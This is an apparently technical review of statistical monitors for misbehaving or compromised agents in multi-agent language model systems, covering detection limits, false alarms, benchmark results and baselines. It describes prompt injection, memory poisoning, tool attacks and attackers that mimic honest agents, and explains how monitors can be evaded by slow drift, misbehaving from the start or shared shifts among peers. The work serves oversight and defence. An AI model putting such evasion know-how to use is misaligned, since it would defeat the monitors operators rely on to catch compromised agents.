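Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the largest value of this statistic over a range of levels, since the operator doesn't know where the excess will appear. In the example with 10,000 agents, τ = 0 and δ = 3, about 107 scores fall beyond the 1% level, compared with 100 expected if every agent were honest. That excess is well within the chance variation of about 10. Beyond the 0.01% level, the average count is 3.4 compared with an expected count of one, an excess of 2.4 standard deviations. Few misbehaving agents score beyond either level, but the excess is easier to detect at the 0.01% level because far fewer honest agents score beyond it. With τ = 2, the average count beyond the 0.01% level is only 1.1, which leaves almost no excess.

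How large must the shift be for any test to work? Donoho and Jin answer this for very large n. They write the share of misbehaving agents as n^(−β) and their shift, in standard deviations of the honest scores, as √(2r ln n). A larger β means rarer misbehaviour, and a larger r means a bigger shift. For β between 1/2 and 1, reliable detection is possible only if r exceeds

- β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4
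- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above 3/4.

Below this boundary, every test fails as n grows. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without requiring the values of β or r. If ten of 10,000 agents misbehave, their share is 10,000^(−3/4), so β is 3/4 and r must exceed 1/4. This puts the boundary at a shift of √(0.5 × ln 10,000), or about 2.1 standard deviations.

Identifying most of the misbehaving agents requires a larger shift. Suppose the detector flags every score above √(2q ln n). Ignoring factors that change slowly with n, it flags about n^(1−q) honest agents, and there are n^(1−β) misbehaving agents. So q must be greater than β to keep the flagged honest agents from outnumbering the misbehaving ones. The threshold must also be below the misbehaving agents' average score to flag most of them, so q must be less than r. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than β, which in this example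 means a shift of about 3.7. If the shift and the threshold are both 3.7, the detector flags, on average, five of the ten misbehaving agents and one honest agent.

For shifts between 2.1 and 3.7, the monitor can detect that some agents are misbehaving but can't identify most of them, though it may be able to identify one or two. Donoho and Jin show that when β is 3/4 or more, a test of the single highest score has the same detection boundary as higher criticism, so for very large n the highest score alone is enough to detect misbehavior in the group. In a group of 10,000 with a shift of 2.1, however, the top scorer would be a misbehaving agent only about 38% of the time.

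Both boundaries are in units of s, so they rise in proportion to s as honest agents differ more. At τ = 2 they are √5 times as large as at τ = 0, reaching 4.8 and 8.3 in units of σ. A shift of 3 is enough to reveal that someone misbehaves when τ is 0. The same shift falls just short when τ is 1, where the boundary is 3.03, and well short when τ is 2.

These boundaries describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they may not hold for as few as 10,000 agents. In the simulations in Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, for groups of about this size, a version of higher criticism that ignores p-values below 1/n needs a threshold of about 3.2 to keep its false alarm rate at 5%. The average excess of 2.4 in the example doesn't reliably reach that threshold, even though the shift of 3 is well above the theoretical boundary of 2.1. The 2004 paper includes a case above the boundary where, even with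 ten billion scores, the expected signal is smaller than the typical noise.

So far, we have assumed that misbehaving agents' scores have the same variance as honest agents' scores. *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures* (Cai, Jeng and Jin, 2011) derives the detection boundary when the variances differ and shows that higher criticism still attains it. In the example, the required shift falls from 2.1 to about 1.3 if the misbehaving agents' scores have twice the variance of the honest ones, and rises to 2.6 if they have half. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) interprets extra variance as variation in the size of the shift. Differences among misbehaving agents therefore help the monitor, because a few of them will have very large shifts, whereas differences among honest agents hurt it. Agents that all misbehave by the same modest amount are harder to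 detect than a group with the same average in which some misbehave much more than others.

It is also hard to tell how many agents are misbehaving. The estimator in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* works in large samples if the share of unusual cases is greater than roughly 1/√n. For 10,000 agents, that threshold is about 1%, or 100 agents, which is ten times the number misbehaving in the example.

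### Which honest agents the detector flags

A false alarm rate of 1% is an average over all honest agents. If τ is 0, each of them faces the same 1% risk in every screening, and the false alarms fall on different agents each time. If τ is greater than 0, the risk depends on the agent's own average. At τ = 2 the threshold is 5.2 above the group mean, which gives the following chances of a flag in a single episode:

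| Agent's own average, relative to the group | If honest | If misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below | almost 0 | 0.001% |
| Equal | 0.00001% | 1.4% |
| 2 above | 0.07% | 42% |
| 4 above | 11% | 96% |

Only 2.3% of honest agents have an average more than 4 above the group's, but they account for about three-quarters of the false alarms. Their honest work looks most like misbehaviour, such as when a coding agent has to open 400 files. Longer observation concentrates the false alarms further, because as the noise averages out, the detector ends up flagging the same 100 honest agents in every screening and none of the other 9,890.

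In the same table, an agent with an ordinary record has a 1.4% chance of being flagged when it starts to misbehave. An agent with an unusually low average, like the billing agent in the first example, has almost no chance.

An overall false alarm rate hides these differences, so an operator should also break it down by role and backbone. If the system cuts a flagged agent's communication links, as BlindGuard and G-Safeguard do, repeated false alarms could deprive the group of specialists it needs.

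### Scores that do not follow a normal distribution

The exact power figures assume that scores are normally distributed. Real scores may have heavier tails, so extreme values would be more common among honest agents. Under the double exponential distribution, for example, 0.7% of honest scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% under the normal distribution. An operator who set the threshold assuming a normal distribution would get about 72 false alarms among 9,990 honest agents instead of 13.

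Heavy tails also move the boundaries. Donoho and Jin give formulas for a family of distributions that includes the double exponential. By these formulas, if 10 of 10,000 agents misbehave, detecting that someone misbehaves requires a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations for double exponential scores, compared with 2.1 for normal scores. Methods that use only the highest score, or that control the false discovery rate, need about 4.9 for double exponential scores, so higher criticism has a larger advantage over them when tails are heavy. For chi-squared scores, such as squared Mahalanobis distances, the boundary has the same form as in the normal case.

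Honest scores may also form clusters. Suppose half of the honest agents have a role that averages 2 below the group mean, and the other half have a role that averages 2 above it. The between-agent spread is again 2, but a threshold of 4.05 is enough for a 1% false alarm rate. Overall power against a shift of 3 is 0.41, compared with 0.16 under a normal distribution with the same τ. But power is 0.83 in the high-scoring role and only 0.001 in the low-scoring one, and all the false alarms fall on the high-scoring role.

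The operator can avoid assuming a particular distribution by setting the threshold from a large set of trusted honest runs. A 1% false alarm rate requires at least several hundred runs, and much lower rates require many more. Standard higher criticism also requires a known honest distribution, but *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) studies tests that don't. These methods can correct a wrong threshold, but they can't separate honest and misbehaving agents whose scores overlap.

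### Misbehaviour along and across the honest variation

With several features, the loss depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose a monitor records how many files each agent opens and how many it copies outside the company. Honest agents open very different numbers of files because their tasks differ, but nearly all copy about the same small number. After rescaling so that σ is 1 for both features, let τ be 2 for files opened and 0 for files copied, and let all the variation be normal and independent. An agent that misbehaves by opening extra files shifts in the direction in which honest agents vary, while one that copies extra files outside the company shifts perpendicular to it.

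The power against a shift of 3, at a 1% false alarm rate, then depends on both the direction and the method:

| Method | Shift in files copied (across) | Shift in files opened (along) |
|---|---|---|
| Score designed for that shift | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The test in the first row requires the operator to know in advance which feature the misbehaviour will change. Mahalanobis distance doesn't require this, but loses some power because it covers changes in every direction. It still accounts for honest agents varying more in files opened than in files copied. Ordinary distance weights both features equally, so the large honest variation in files opened also sets the threshold for files copied, and power against the copying agent falls from 0.55 to 0.04.

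Detectors that compare embeddings or activations may not separate honest variation from misbehavior. The cosine distance used by Xu and colleagues gives a change of topic and a change of intent the same score if both leave the activations at the same angle to the stored average. If honest topics vary widely, the threshold has to allow for that variation in every direction. A method that weights each direction by how much honest runs vary along it could do better, given enough honest runs to estimate that variation.

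Adding features therefore helps most when honest agents agree on them and misbehaviour changes them. A feature on which honest agents differ widely can make an unweighted detector worse. Combining weak evidence across many agents is also harder when each agent has several features. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) describes it as unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests in that setting. No weighting helps much against a misbehaving agent that differs only in opening more files, because the number of files opened is the one feature on which honest agents already differ.

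## How well do these detectors work on language model agents?

According to the formulas, detectors should do best when honest agents resemble one another. Most of the developers' tests use such groups, with all the agents discussing the same question and an attacker controlling a few. Detectors often score high in these tests, but their scores are lower and less consistent when agents have separate jobs.

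### Attacks on agents that answer the same question

In the main tests of *BlindGuard*, agents running on GPT-4o-mini discuss a question over three rounds, and an attacker controls exactly three of them. The attacker plants instructions in their prompts, poisons their memory or exploits the software tools they use. The agents exchange messages along a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. Six combinations of attack and question set on four networks make 24 conditions, with these AUROCs:

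| Detector | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| BlindGuard | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| PREM | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| DOMINANT | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| TAM | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The last three are general methods for finding odd points in a network, and like BlindGuard, they need no labelled attackers. An average of 0.79 is well above guessing, but if the scores follow the normal model of the previous section, a detector with that average would catch only about 12% of compromised agents at a 1% false alarm rate.

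BlindGuard did worst on mathematics problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. It did best against tool attacks, though PREM and DOMINANT averaged slightly higher. Training helped more against some attacks than others. Against planted instructions on common-sense questions, BlindGuard averaged 0.79, while the same similarity score applied to raw embeddings, without training, averaged 0.70. Against poisoned memory on the same questions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.73.

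G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores depend on training with the same type of attack. When the researchers trained it on planted instructions and tested it on poisoned memory, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, from at least 0.94 when the training and test attacks matched. BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.79 in that test. An operator who can't predict the next attack should therefore expect G-Safeguard to perform much worse than those near-perfect scores.

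BlindGuard still detected compromised agents when the attacker tried to make them resemble honest ones. The attacker gave them the correct answer and told them to mimic the reasoning behind it while arguing for the wrong one. The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84, about the same as without the imitation.

Knowing the number of attackers helped BlindGuard in some networks but not in others. In the star and random networks, memory attacks succeeded about 9% of the time when it flagged the top three agents, about 15% when it used a fixed threshold, and about a quarter of the time with no defence. In the chain and the tree, the fixed threshold worked about as well as flagging the top three.

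Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six datasets with the same three kinds of attack, and they report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences.

### Roles and timing

Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard in two modes. In one, all the agents reply in coordinated rounds, while in the other, each agent acts as soon as the work it depends on is ready. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b. The attacks covered five scenarios, with 0% to 40% of the agents compromised.

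The paper's main measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the five scenarios, the results are:

| Detector | Mode | Compromised agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Rounds | 94% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| AcMAS | Independent | 93% | 6% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
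| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 80% | 23% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| G-Safeguard | Independent | 51% | 48% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 61% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| BlindGuard | Independent | 39% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Xu and colleagues summarise the rival methods' F1 as 0.72 in rounds and 0.38 in independent mode. This exaggerates the drop, because the first figure is G-Safeguard's alone and the second is the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. The separate drops are still severe, from 0.71 to 0.43 for G-Safeguard and from 0.56 to 0.33 for BlindGuard. In independent mode, G-Safeguard flagged honest agents almost as often as compromised ones, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones.

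Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, because a detector that learned from complete rounds has to cope with late messages and idle agents. But they also describe the agents' roles differently in the two modes. Agents in rounds typically share one prompt, whereas independent agents have roles such as coordinator, worker or reviewer, each with its own prompt. Elsewhere they state that both modes used identical roles. If so, timing explains the drop, but if the roles also differed, the data can't separate the two effects.

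One of the five scenarios uses HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and divides the work among five specialists, including one that retrieves documents and one that writes the final answer. G-Safeguard's F1 on HotPotQA was 0.42 in independent mode and 0.70 in rounds, slightly below its 0.74 on common-sense questions. This suggests that timing is the larger cause, though the two scenarios also involve different attacks.

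Timing alone can make honest agents differ. One agent may be planning while another checks a finished answer, so their texts will differ even if their prompts are the same. This would increase the between-agent spread for a detector that compares the texts.

AcMAS's results barely changed between the two modes, even though in independent mode it compared every agent with one fixed average of normal activations. If the agents did have different roles, those roles changed their activations less than the attacks did. A change of task had a much larger effect. AcMAS flagged every honest agent on tool-using tasks when its average came from 100 runs on common-sense questions, and it still did so after 100 tool-using runs were added, giving both tasks equal weight. The false alarm rate fell to 16% with 200 tool-using runs and to 7% with 300. Xu and colleagues suggest discarding the old average when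 the task changes and computing a new one, which takes only 50 to 100 runs.

F1 can be misleading. In the same test, even when AcMAS flagged every honest agent, its F1 was 0.49, higher than that of G-Safeguard or BlindGuard in independent mode.

On HotPotQA in rounds, AcMAS's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when the researchers stopped updating the stored average. This drop is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.93 in independent mode, where the average is never updated.

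The design of the attacks may also have made detection easier. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the honest agents all share one prompt and the attackers have another, which tells them to answer from the passages they receive and convince the others. A detector could score well by recognising the attackers' prompt. Such a detector might also flag an honest agent whose operator had asked it to argue for a position.

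On HotPotQA, the group also finished fewer tasks when a defense removed specialists than when it corrected them. Completion was 68% when G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged, compared with 96% when AcMAS corrected the flagged agents' activations. Despite AcMAS's better detection, completion was again 68% when the researchers had it isolate agents too, because the group still needed the compromised agent's part of the work.

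### Ordinary errors in an escape room

Ma and colleagues used their escape-room benchmark, MAADBench, to test 25 detectors on mistakes that agents made without any attacker. In one room, an observer agent has to choose between two notes containing computer code, one of which can't run. A clue solver works out the number the code produces. The observer then has to pick the real thermometer over a fake one that reads −218 °C in a comfortable room. An item manager adds the number to the real reading, and the observer checks whether the puzzle is solved. In rooms with interlocking puzzles, a planner chooses the order in which to solve them.

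The program that builds each room also stores the answers, so the labels cost almost nothing. Ma and colleagues estimate that labels for an earlier dataset, which relied on three experts, cost about $9 per run. They ran 200 rooms with each of five language models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The detector tests used 17,180 labelled actions, of which 19.7% were wrong.

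The detectors differed in how much they learned from labels. In the table, each one flags as many actions as there are errors, so the share of errors it catches equals its published F1, and the false alarm rate follows from its published balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Training data | AUROC | Errors flagged | Correct actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labels for all training actions | 0.88 | 59% | 9% |
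| DeepSAD | Labels for 5% of errors | 0.80 | 49% | 11% |
| DOMINANT | Correct actions only | 0.70 | 27% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a language model judge | None | 0.60 | 33% | 15% |
| BlindGuard | Correct actions only | 0.42 | 13% | 19% |
| Random scores | None | 0.49 | 18% | 18% |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the best of the 25. G-Safeguard reached 0.83 with all the labels and 0.80 with only a few of them. The four language model judges scored between 0.54 and 0.60 without examples, and only between 0.57 and 0.63 when given three correct and three wrong actions as examples. DOMINANT had the highest AUROC of any method that trained on correct actions only, but at this threshold it caught fewer errors than the Gemma judge.

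Even XGBoost's result may overstate its performance on entirely new runs. Ma and colleagues split individual actions at random between training and testing, so actions from the same run could end up in both sets. Each action's text features include everything the agents had written up to that point, so training and test actions can share much of their text. Setting the threshold also requires knowing the number of errors.

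### Different kinds of step

Some steps in an escape room are much harder than others. Agents got the final instrument reading wrong 43% of the time, but misjudged whether the puzzle was solved only 0.5% of the time. A detector can therefore do well by learning which kinds of step tend to fail, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones of the same kind. If the five steps that every puzzle requires are equally common, a score based only on the kind of step would have an AUROC of about 0.82, close to G-Safeguard's result.

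Ma and colleagues also published the AUROC within each kind of step. The averages can be set beside the overall figures:

| Detector | All steps together | Average within each kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| G-Safeguard, all labels | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B with six examples | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.38 | 0.58 |

DOMINANT's apparent skill disappears when steps are compared only with others of the same kind, which suggests that its score mostly reflects the kind of step. The local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours, ranked errors as more normal than correct actions over all steps, but did somewhat better than chance within kinds of step. Honest variation between kinds of step seems to have masked the errors, as the model of between-agent spread would predict. The larger Gemma judge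 also improved within kinds of step and matched G-Safeguard.

The comparison is rough because the averages give every kind of step equal weight, including kinds with so few errors that their scores vary widely between test splits. Still, the gaps for DOMINANT and the local outlier factor are large, and an overall AUROC does not show them.

The detectors also generally found errors more easily in runs from DeepSeek-R1 than in runs from the GPT models. The AUROC of the larger Gemma judge with examples varied by nearly 0.38 across backbones. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied much less, but their training data included all five backbones, so this doesn't show how well they would work on a new one.

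Many of the labelled errors were inherited from another agent's mistake. For example, an item manager might give a wrong final reading because it had correctly added a wrong number from the clue solver. In puzzles with several errors, G-Safeguard trained on all the labels caught 68% of the last errors and 64% of the middle ones, but only 17% of the first. For XGBoost the figures were 67%, 65% and 38%. The first error is the one an operator most needs to find, and it was usually the hardest for detectors trained on labels to catch.

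### How far the results carry over

Several detectors appear in more than one of these studies, with very different average AUROCs:

| Detector | Attacks in *BlindGuard* | Attacks in rounds, Xu and colleagues | Attacks on independent agents, Xu and colleagues | Errors, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| BlindGuard | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| DOMINANT | 0.61 | not tested | not tested | 0.70 |
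| TAM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

BlindGuard reports a figure of 0.79, and other researchers measured 0.80 in the closest comparison, on attacks in rounds. It does better than DOMINANT at finding attackers but worse at finding errors. Part of the reason may be that BlindGuard normally compares agents' replies, while the benchmark's graphs store a system prompt at each agent's node and put the replies on the links between agents. The agents' roles may matter too, since an observer and a clue solver write about different things even when both are right.

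TAM's AUROC of 0.21 is too far below 0.5 to be guessing, and reversing its ranking would give 0.79. TAM treats an agent as anomalous if it differs from its neighbours, so the honest agents must have resembled their neighbours less than the compromised ones did. That could happen if the honest agents were doing different jobs while the compromised agents all pushed similar content, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

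Lei Ma and Haowen Xu co-wrote both outside evaluations of BlindGuard, so the two are not fully independent of each other. Their benchmark for errors doesn't include AcMAS or XG-Guard. It also can't measure how well any detector detects malice, because all its anomalies are mistakes. An agent trying to deceive may avoid the visible signs that accompany a mistake.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of differences among honest agents. Ma and colleagues used five backbones, but all the agents in a run had the same one. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on four backbones and on groups of 8 to 80 agents. Its accuracy was above 97% on each backbone, but they also used one backbone per group and left mixed groups to future work. A direct test would compare groups whose honest agents share one role and backbone with groups whose honest agents have several, keeping the task, timing and attack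 the same. It would measure how many attackers each detector catches at the same false alarm rate.

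## Does comparing agents with their peers, their role or their own past restore the power?

A conditional baseline, such as an agent's own record or its peers' work, can recover most of the power that a pooled baseline loses because honest agents differ. But every such comparison creates new ways to miss misbehaviour.

The table continues the earlier example, with within-agent noise σ = 1, between-agent spread τ = 2, a shift δ = 3 and a 1% false alarm rate. If all honest agents were alike, the power would be 0.75.

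| Baseline | Situation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Honest agents differ | 0.16 |
| Own past | 10 earlier honest episodes | 0.70 |
| Own past | 3 earlier honest episodes | 0.61 |
| Own past | Agent misbehaved from the start | 0.01 |
| Average of 5 peers | Peers honest and alike | 0.66 |
| Average of 5 peers | Honest averages within the role have a spread of 1 | 0.35 |
| Average of 5 peers | 2 of the 5 peers share the shift | 0.25 |
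| Own past and peers | 10 earlier episodes, 5 honest peers | 0.61 |

### An agent's own past

Suppose the monitor has k earlier honest episodes from an agent and subtracts their average score from the new one. The agent's usual level is part of both numbers, so it cancels, and τ disappears with it. What remains is the noise in the new episode plus the error in the average, with a combined variance of σ²(1 + 1/k). The power is

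power = Φ(δ / (σ√(1 + 1/k)) − z)

Even three episodes bring the power to 0.61, but this assumes the operator knows σ, for example from the records of many similar agents. If the monitor has to estimate σ from the same three episodes, the threshold must also allow for the error in that estimate, and the power falls to about 0.14. With ten episodes, it is just over 0.5.

Banks have long compared accounts with their own past to find stolen cards. In 2001, the statisticians Richard Bolton and David Hand described a version called break point analysis, which moves a window along an account's transactions and tests whether the newest ones differ from those just before them.

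If an agent has misbehaved since its first day, its past and present scores contain the same shift, so comparing them cancels the misbehaviour too. The detector then flags the agent no more often than an honest one. The detector can also wrongly flag an honest agent whose work changes. If an audit raises the billing agent's score by 3, the detector flags it 70% of the time, because the calculation is the same whether honest work or misbehaviour caused the shift.

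Because agents can change gradually, or drift, the operator has to choose how quickly the baseline should follow the agent. Suppose a misbehaving agent raises its score by 0.1 per episode. If the baseline is the average of its last ten episodes, it lags the agent by only 0.55, and the chance of a flag in any one episode stays below 4%. After 30 episodes the agent is 3 above its starting point, and a baseline fixed at the start would flag it 70% of the time. But honest agents drift too. If their averages have moved since the recorded episodes by amounts with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% lowers the fixed baseline's power from 0.70 to 0.40.

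### Peers that do the same work

Comparing an agent with its peers on the same day solves the audit problem, because the audit raises all the billing agents' scores together. The comparison can also catch an agent that has always misbehaved. With m honest peers at the same usual level, the difference between the agent's score and the peers' average has variance σ²(1 + 1/m), the same form as before. The power is 0.66 with five peers, 0.55 with two and 0.42 with one. This method can't be used for a specialist with no peers.

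Peers can also misbehave. If two of the five peers share the shift of 3, the peers' average rises by 1.2, so the agent stands out by only 1.8 and the power drops to 0.25. Using the median instead of the average raises the power only to about 0.35, but it loses little power when all the peers are honest. If all five share the shift, as they might when someone changes the instructions for the whole role, the agent doesn't stand out at all.

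The operator also has to decide which agents count as peers. Bolton and Hand's peer group analysis, from the same 2001 work, finds the accounts that behaved most like a given account in the past, then checks whether that account moves away from them. An operator could apply this to agents by comparing how much an agent has changed with how much its peers have changed. This cancels out each agent's usual level and any change common to the group. With ten earlier episodes and five honest peers, the power is 0.61, slightly below that of either comparison alone, but neither permanent differences between agents nor a shared audit would cause extra false alarms. The method would still miss an agent that had misbehaved from the start.

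The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, finds comparison groups without using any history. It compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. Suppose five billing agents open 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 files, a sixth opens 60, and five coding agents open 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500. The coding agent that opens 500 is 50 files from its nearest neighbour, while the billing agent that opens 60 is only 38 from its own. But a gap of 50 is ordinary among the coding agents, and 38 is far larger than the gaps of 1 among the other billing agents, so the method picks out the billing agent that opens 60.

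Comparing an agent with its nearest neighbours fails if enough misbehaving agents open about 60 files, because they become one another's neighbours and form a dense group. An agent's nearest neighbours may also be doing different work, which may be why the method did better in the escape-room tests when it was applied within each kind of step.

### Predicting what an agent would do here

A role describes an agent's situation only roughly. A more detailed baseline predicts what an honest agent would do given everything the monitor can observe at that moment. The monitor then scores how surprising the agent's actual behaviour is under that prediction.

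Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), built such a detector for agents that had learned to play games as a team through trial and error. After the agents have finished learning, each one gets a separate neural network for every teammate. The network receives what its owner has observed so far and gives a probability for each action the teammate could take next. The score is the average, over all steps, of

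log(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action)

The score is 0 if the teammate always takes the most likely action, and negative otherwise. If the most likely action has probability 0.9 and the teammate takes one with probability 0.01, that step contributes −4.5. If four actions are equally likely, any of them contributes 0, so the score doesn't penalise a teammate for being unpredictable when any agent would be. An agent flags a teammate whose score falls below a threshold.

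Differences between honest agents matter little here because each teammate has its own predictor. One test used a team of ten from the game StarCraft II, with seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, and the detector never had to compare a Medivac with a Marine. An attacker controlled one member of the team, either directly or by falsifying what it observed. Kazari and colleagues report these AUROCs:

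| Game | Attack on actions | Attack on observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 5 agents | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, 10 agents | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Predator and prey, 3 hunters | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Foraging for food, 5 agents | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that knew the detector and tried to avoid it. In most of the games, an attacker could hide only by playing much as an honest agent would, which limited the damage. But in the foraging game, one attack did as much damage as the unrestricted attack and was detected only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or that the task may depend on such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

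Training the predictors may be a greater obstacle for operators of language model agents. The number of predictors grows with the square of the team's size, so ten agents need 90, and each predictor was trained on 20,000 episodes of play. The agents must also stay unchanged after that training, so replacing a backbone model would mean retraining the predictors.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that spread out to monitor an area. A neural network trained only on simulated honest behaviour estimates how likely a robot's movement is, given the positions of the other robots and the shape of the area. The best version caught at least 80% of each of five kinds of antagonist with a false alarm rate below 5%.

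The context is essential in this task because the antagonist changes how honest robots behave. Each robot tries to cover the space nearest to it, so when an antagonist heads for a particular spot, the honest robots move away from that spot. Their movements would look unusual to a monitor that didn't use the antagonist's position.

But the context used to judge an agent can also come from that agent. One of the antagonists reports false positions that match honest behaviour until it has reached its target. In the games, by contrast, only the victim received falsified observations, and its teammates predicted its actions from their own observations. The same distinction applies to a language model agent that reads an email containing planted instructions. A predictor that also read the email might correctly predict that the agent would obey, so the agent's behaviour would not be surprising.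 The predictor should instead predict what the agent would do given its assigned task and information from trusted sources.

### Rules that every agent shares

Honest agents with different jobs may still have to follow some of the same rules. *Distributed motion misbehavior detection in teams of heterogeneous aerial robots* (Martini, Di Baccio and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor for robots that have different goals and ways of moving. The monitor checks only whether each robot follows the common rules for interacting with the others.

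Their example is a rule for avoiding collisions. An aircraft flies straight until another comes closer than a set distance, then shifts to a parallel path on its left, and returns once the other is far enough away. The observer works out which paths the rules allow in the current situation, and treats the aircraft as misbehaving if its actual path isn't close enough to any of them. The observer doesn't need to know where the aircraft is going, so differences in destination don't cause false alarms.

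An aircraft may turn to avoid something the observer can't see. In Martini and colleagues' method, the observer therefore checks whether any unseen aircraft could explain the turn, then exchanges information with other observers to find out whether one was there. They assume that this information is correct, even when it comes from a robot that is breaking the movement rules. An operator of language model agents often can't assume this.

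For the three agents in the first example, a shared rule might forbid copying customer data outside the company, however many files each agent opens. Honest agents agree on the number of forbidden copies they make, and power was highest for such features in the earlier calculations. The rule can't detect misbehaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Wenger and colleagues also point out that fixed rules may be hard to write when honest behaviour is learned or depends on many details of the situation.

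### Learning the normal workflow

Language model agents often follow recognisable workflows, which a monitor can learn from records of their tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns an agent's past workflows into rules. One of the test agents advises patients on which hospital department to visit. It looks up the patient's symptoms, calls a tool that recommends departments and fetches a checklist for each one.

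A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. TraceAegis uses past runs to identify which tools depend on earlier ones and which are interchangeable. It then splits the run into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, so the order of the checklists no longer counts as a difference. A language model summarises similar units into rules, such as referring patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics.

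To check a new run, TraceAegis first looks for units it has never encountered. If all are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions hold. Sending someone with back pain to psychiatry would use a familiar sequence of tools but break the condition. The table compares TraceAegis with the language model DeepSeek-V3 judging runs without the learned rules. TraceAegis used the same model. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and accuracy, which imply 300 normal test runs per agent:

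| Agent | Method | Abnormal runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital advice | Model alone | 78% | 5% |
| Hospital advice | TraceAegis | 96% | 3% |
| Purchasing | Model alone | 76% | 4% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 93% | 7% |

The gain is clear for the hospital agent, but for the purchasing agent, some of the gain may come from flagging more runs of every kind. In a company exercise, Liu and colleagues caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences planted in the work of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities.

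All these agents follow largely fixed workflows, so their honest behaviour varies little. A research agent that chooses its own steps would often produce an honest sequence that TraceAegis had never recorded and would therefore flag. Errors in the history are also hard to remove because, by design, new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. If a misbehaving run gets into the history, TraceAegis may continue to treat its sequence as normal.

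In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) base each agent's baseline on its description instead of its history, so even a new agent has one. A language model reads the agent's role and tools and lists expected normal and abnormal behaviours, which security experts then correct. The researchers look for suspicious paths and for problems in individual messages and tool calls, and refer a suspicious path to a person if nothing else on it looks wrong. They decided against treating every path outside the expected ones as a possible attack because this would cause too many false alarms.

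One of He and colleagues' two case studies is of an email assistant. An attacker sends it a message asking it to forward a malicious link to someone else. One agent classifies the email as needing an automatic reply, another writes the reply, and a tool sends it. The same agents and tools act in the same order when the assistant answers a harmless email, so the sequence alone doesn't reveal the attack. He and colleagues detect it from the content and the recipient. The two case studies show that this can work, but they can't establish how often it would flag honest agents.

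### A threshold for each group

Once the operator has chosen a baseline, conformal calibration can set the threshold without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The operator collects n scores from trusted honest runs, called calibration scores, and gives each new run the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the run if p is at or below the target false alarm rate. If the new honest run is exchangeable with the n calibration runs, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is at most the target rate. This is because the new run's score is equally likely to hold any rank. Among 100 runs, for example, it is the highest 1% of the time.

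A 1% false alarm rate therefore requires at least 99 calibration runs, and with exactly 99, a new run is flagged only if it outscores all of them. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, there is a 14% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 2%, so several hundred runs are safer.

Calibrating each role separately can restore power when the roles account for most of the differences. In the earlier example, where the roles average 2 below and 2 above the group mean, a shared threshold catches almost no misbehaving agents in the low-scoring role. An accurate threshold for each role catches 75% in both. But each role then needs its own calibration runs, and 20 runs can't support a false alarm rate below 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

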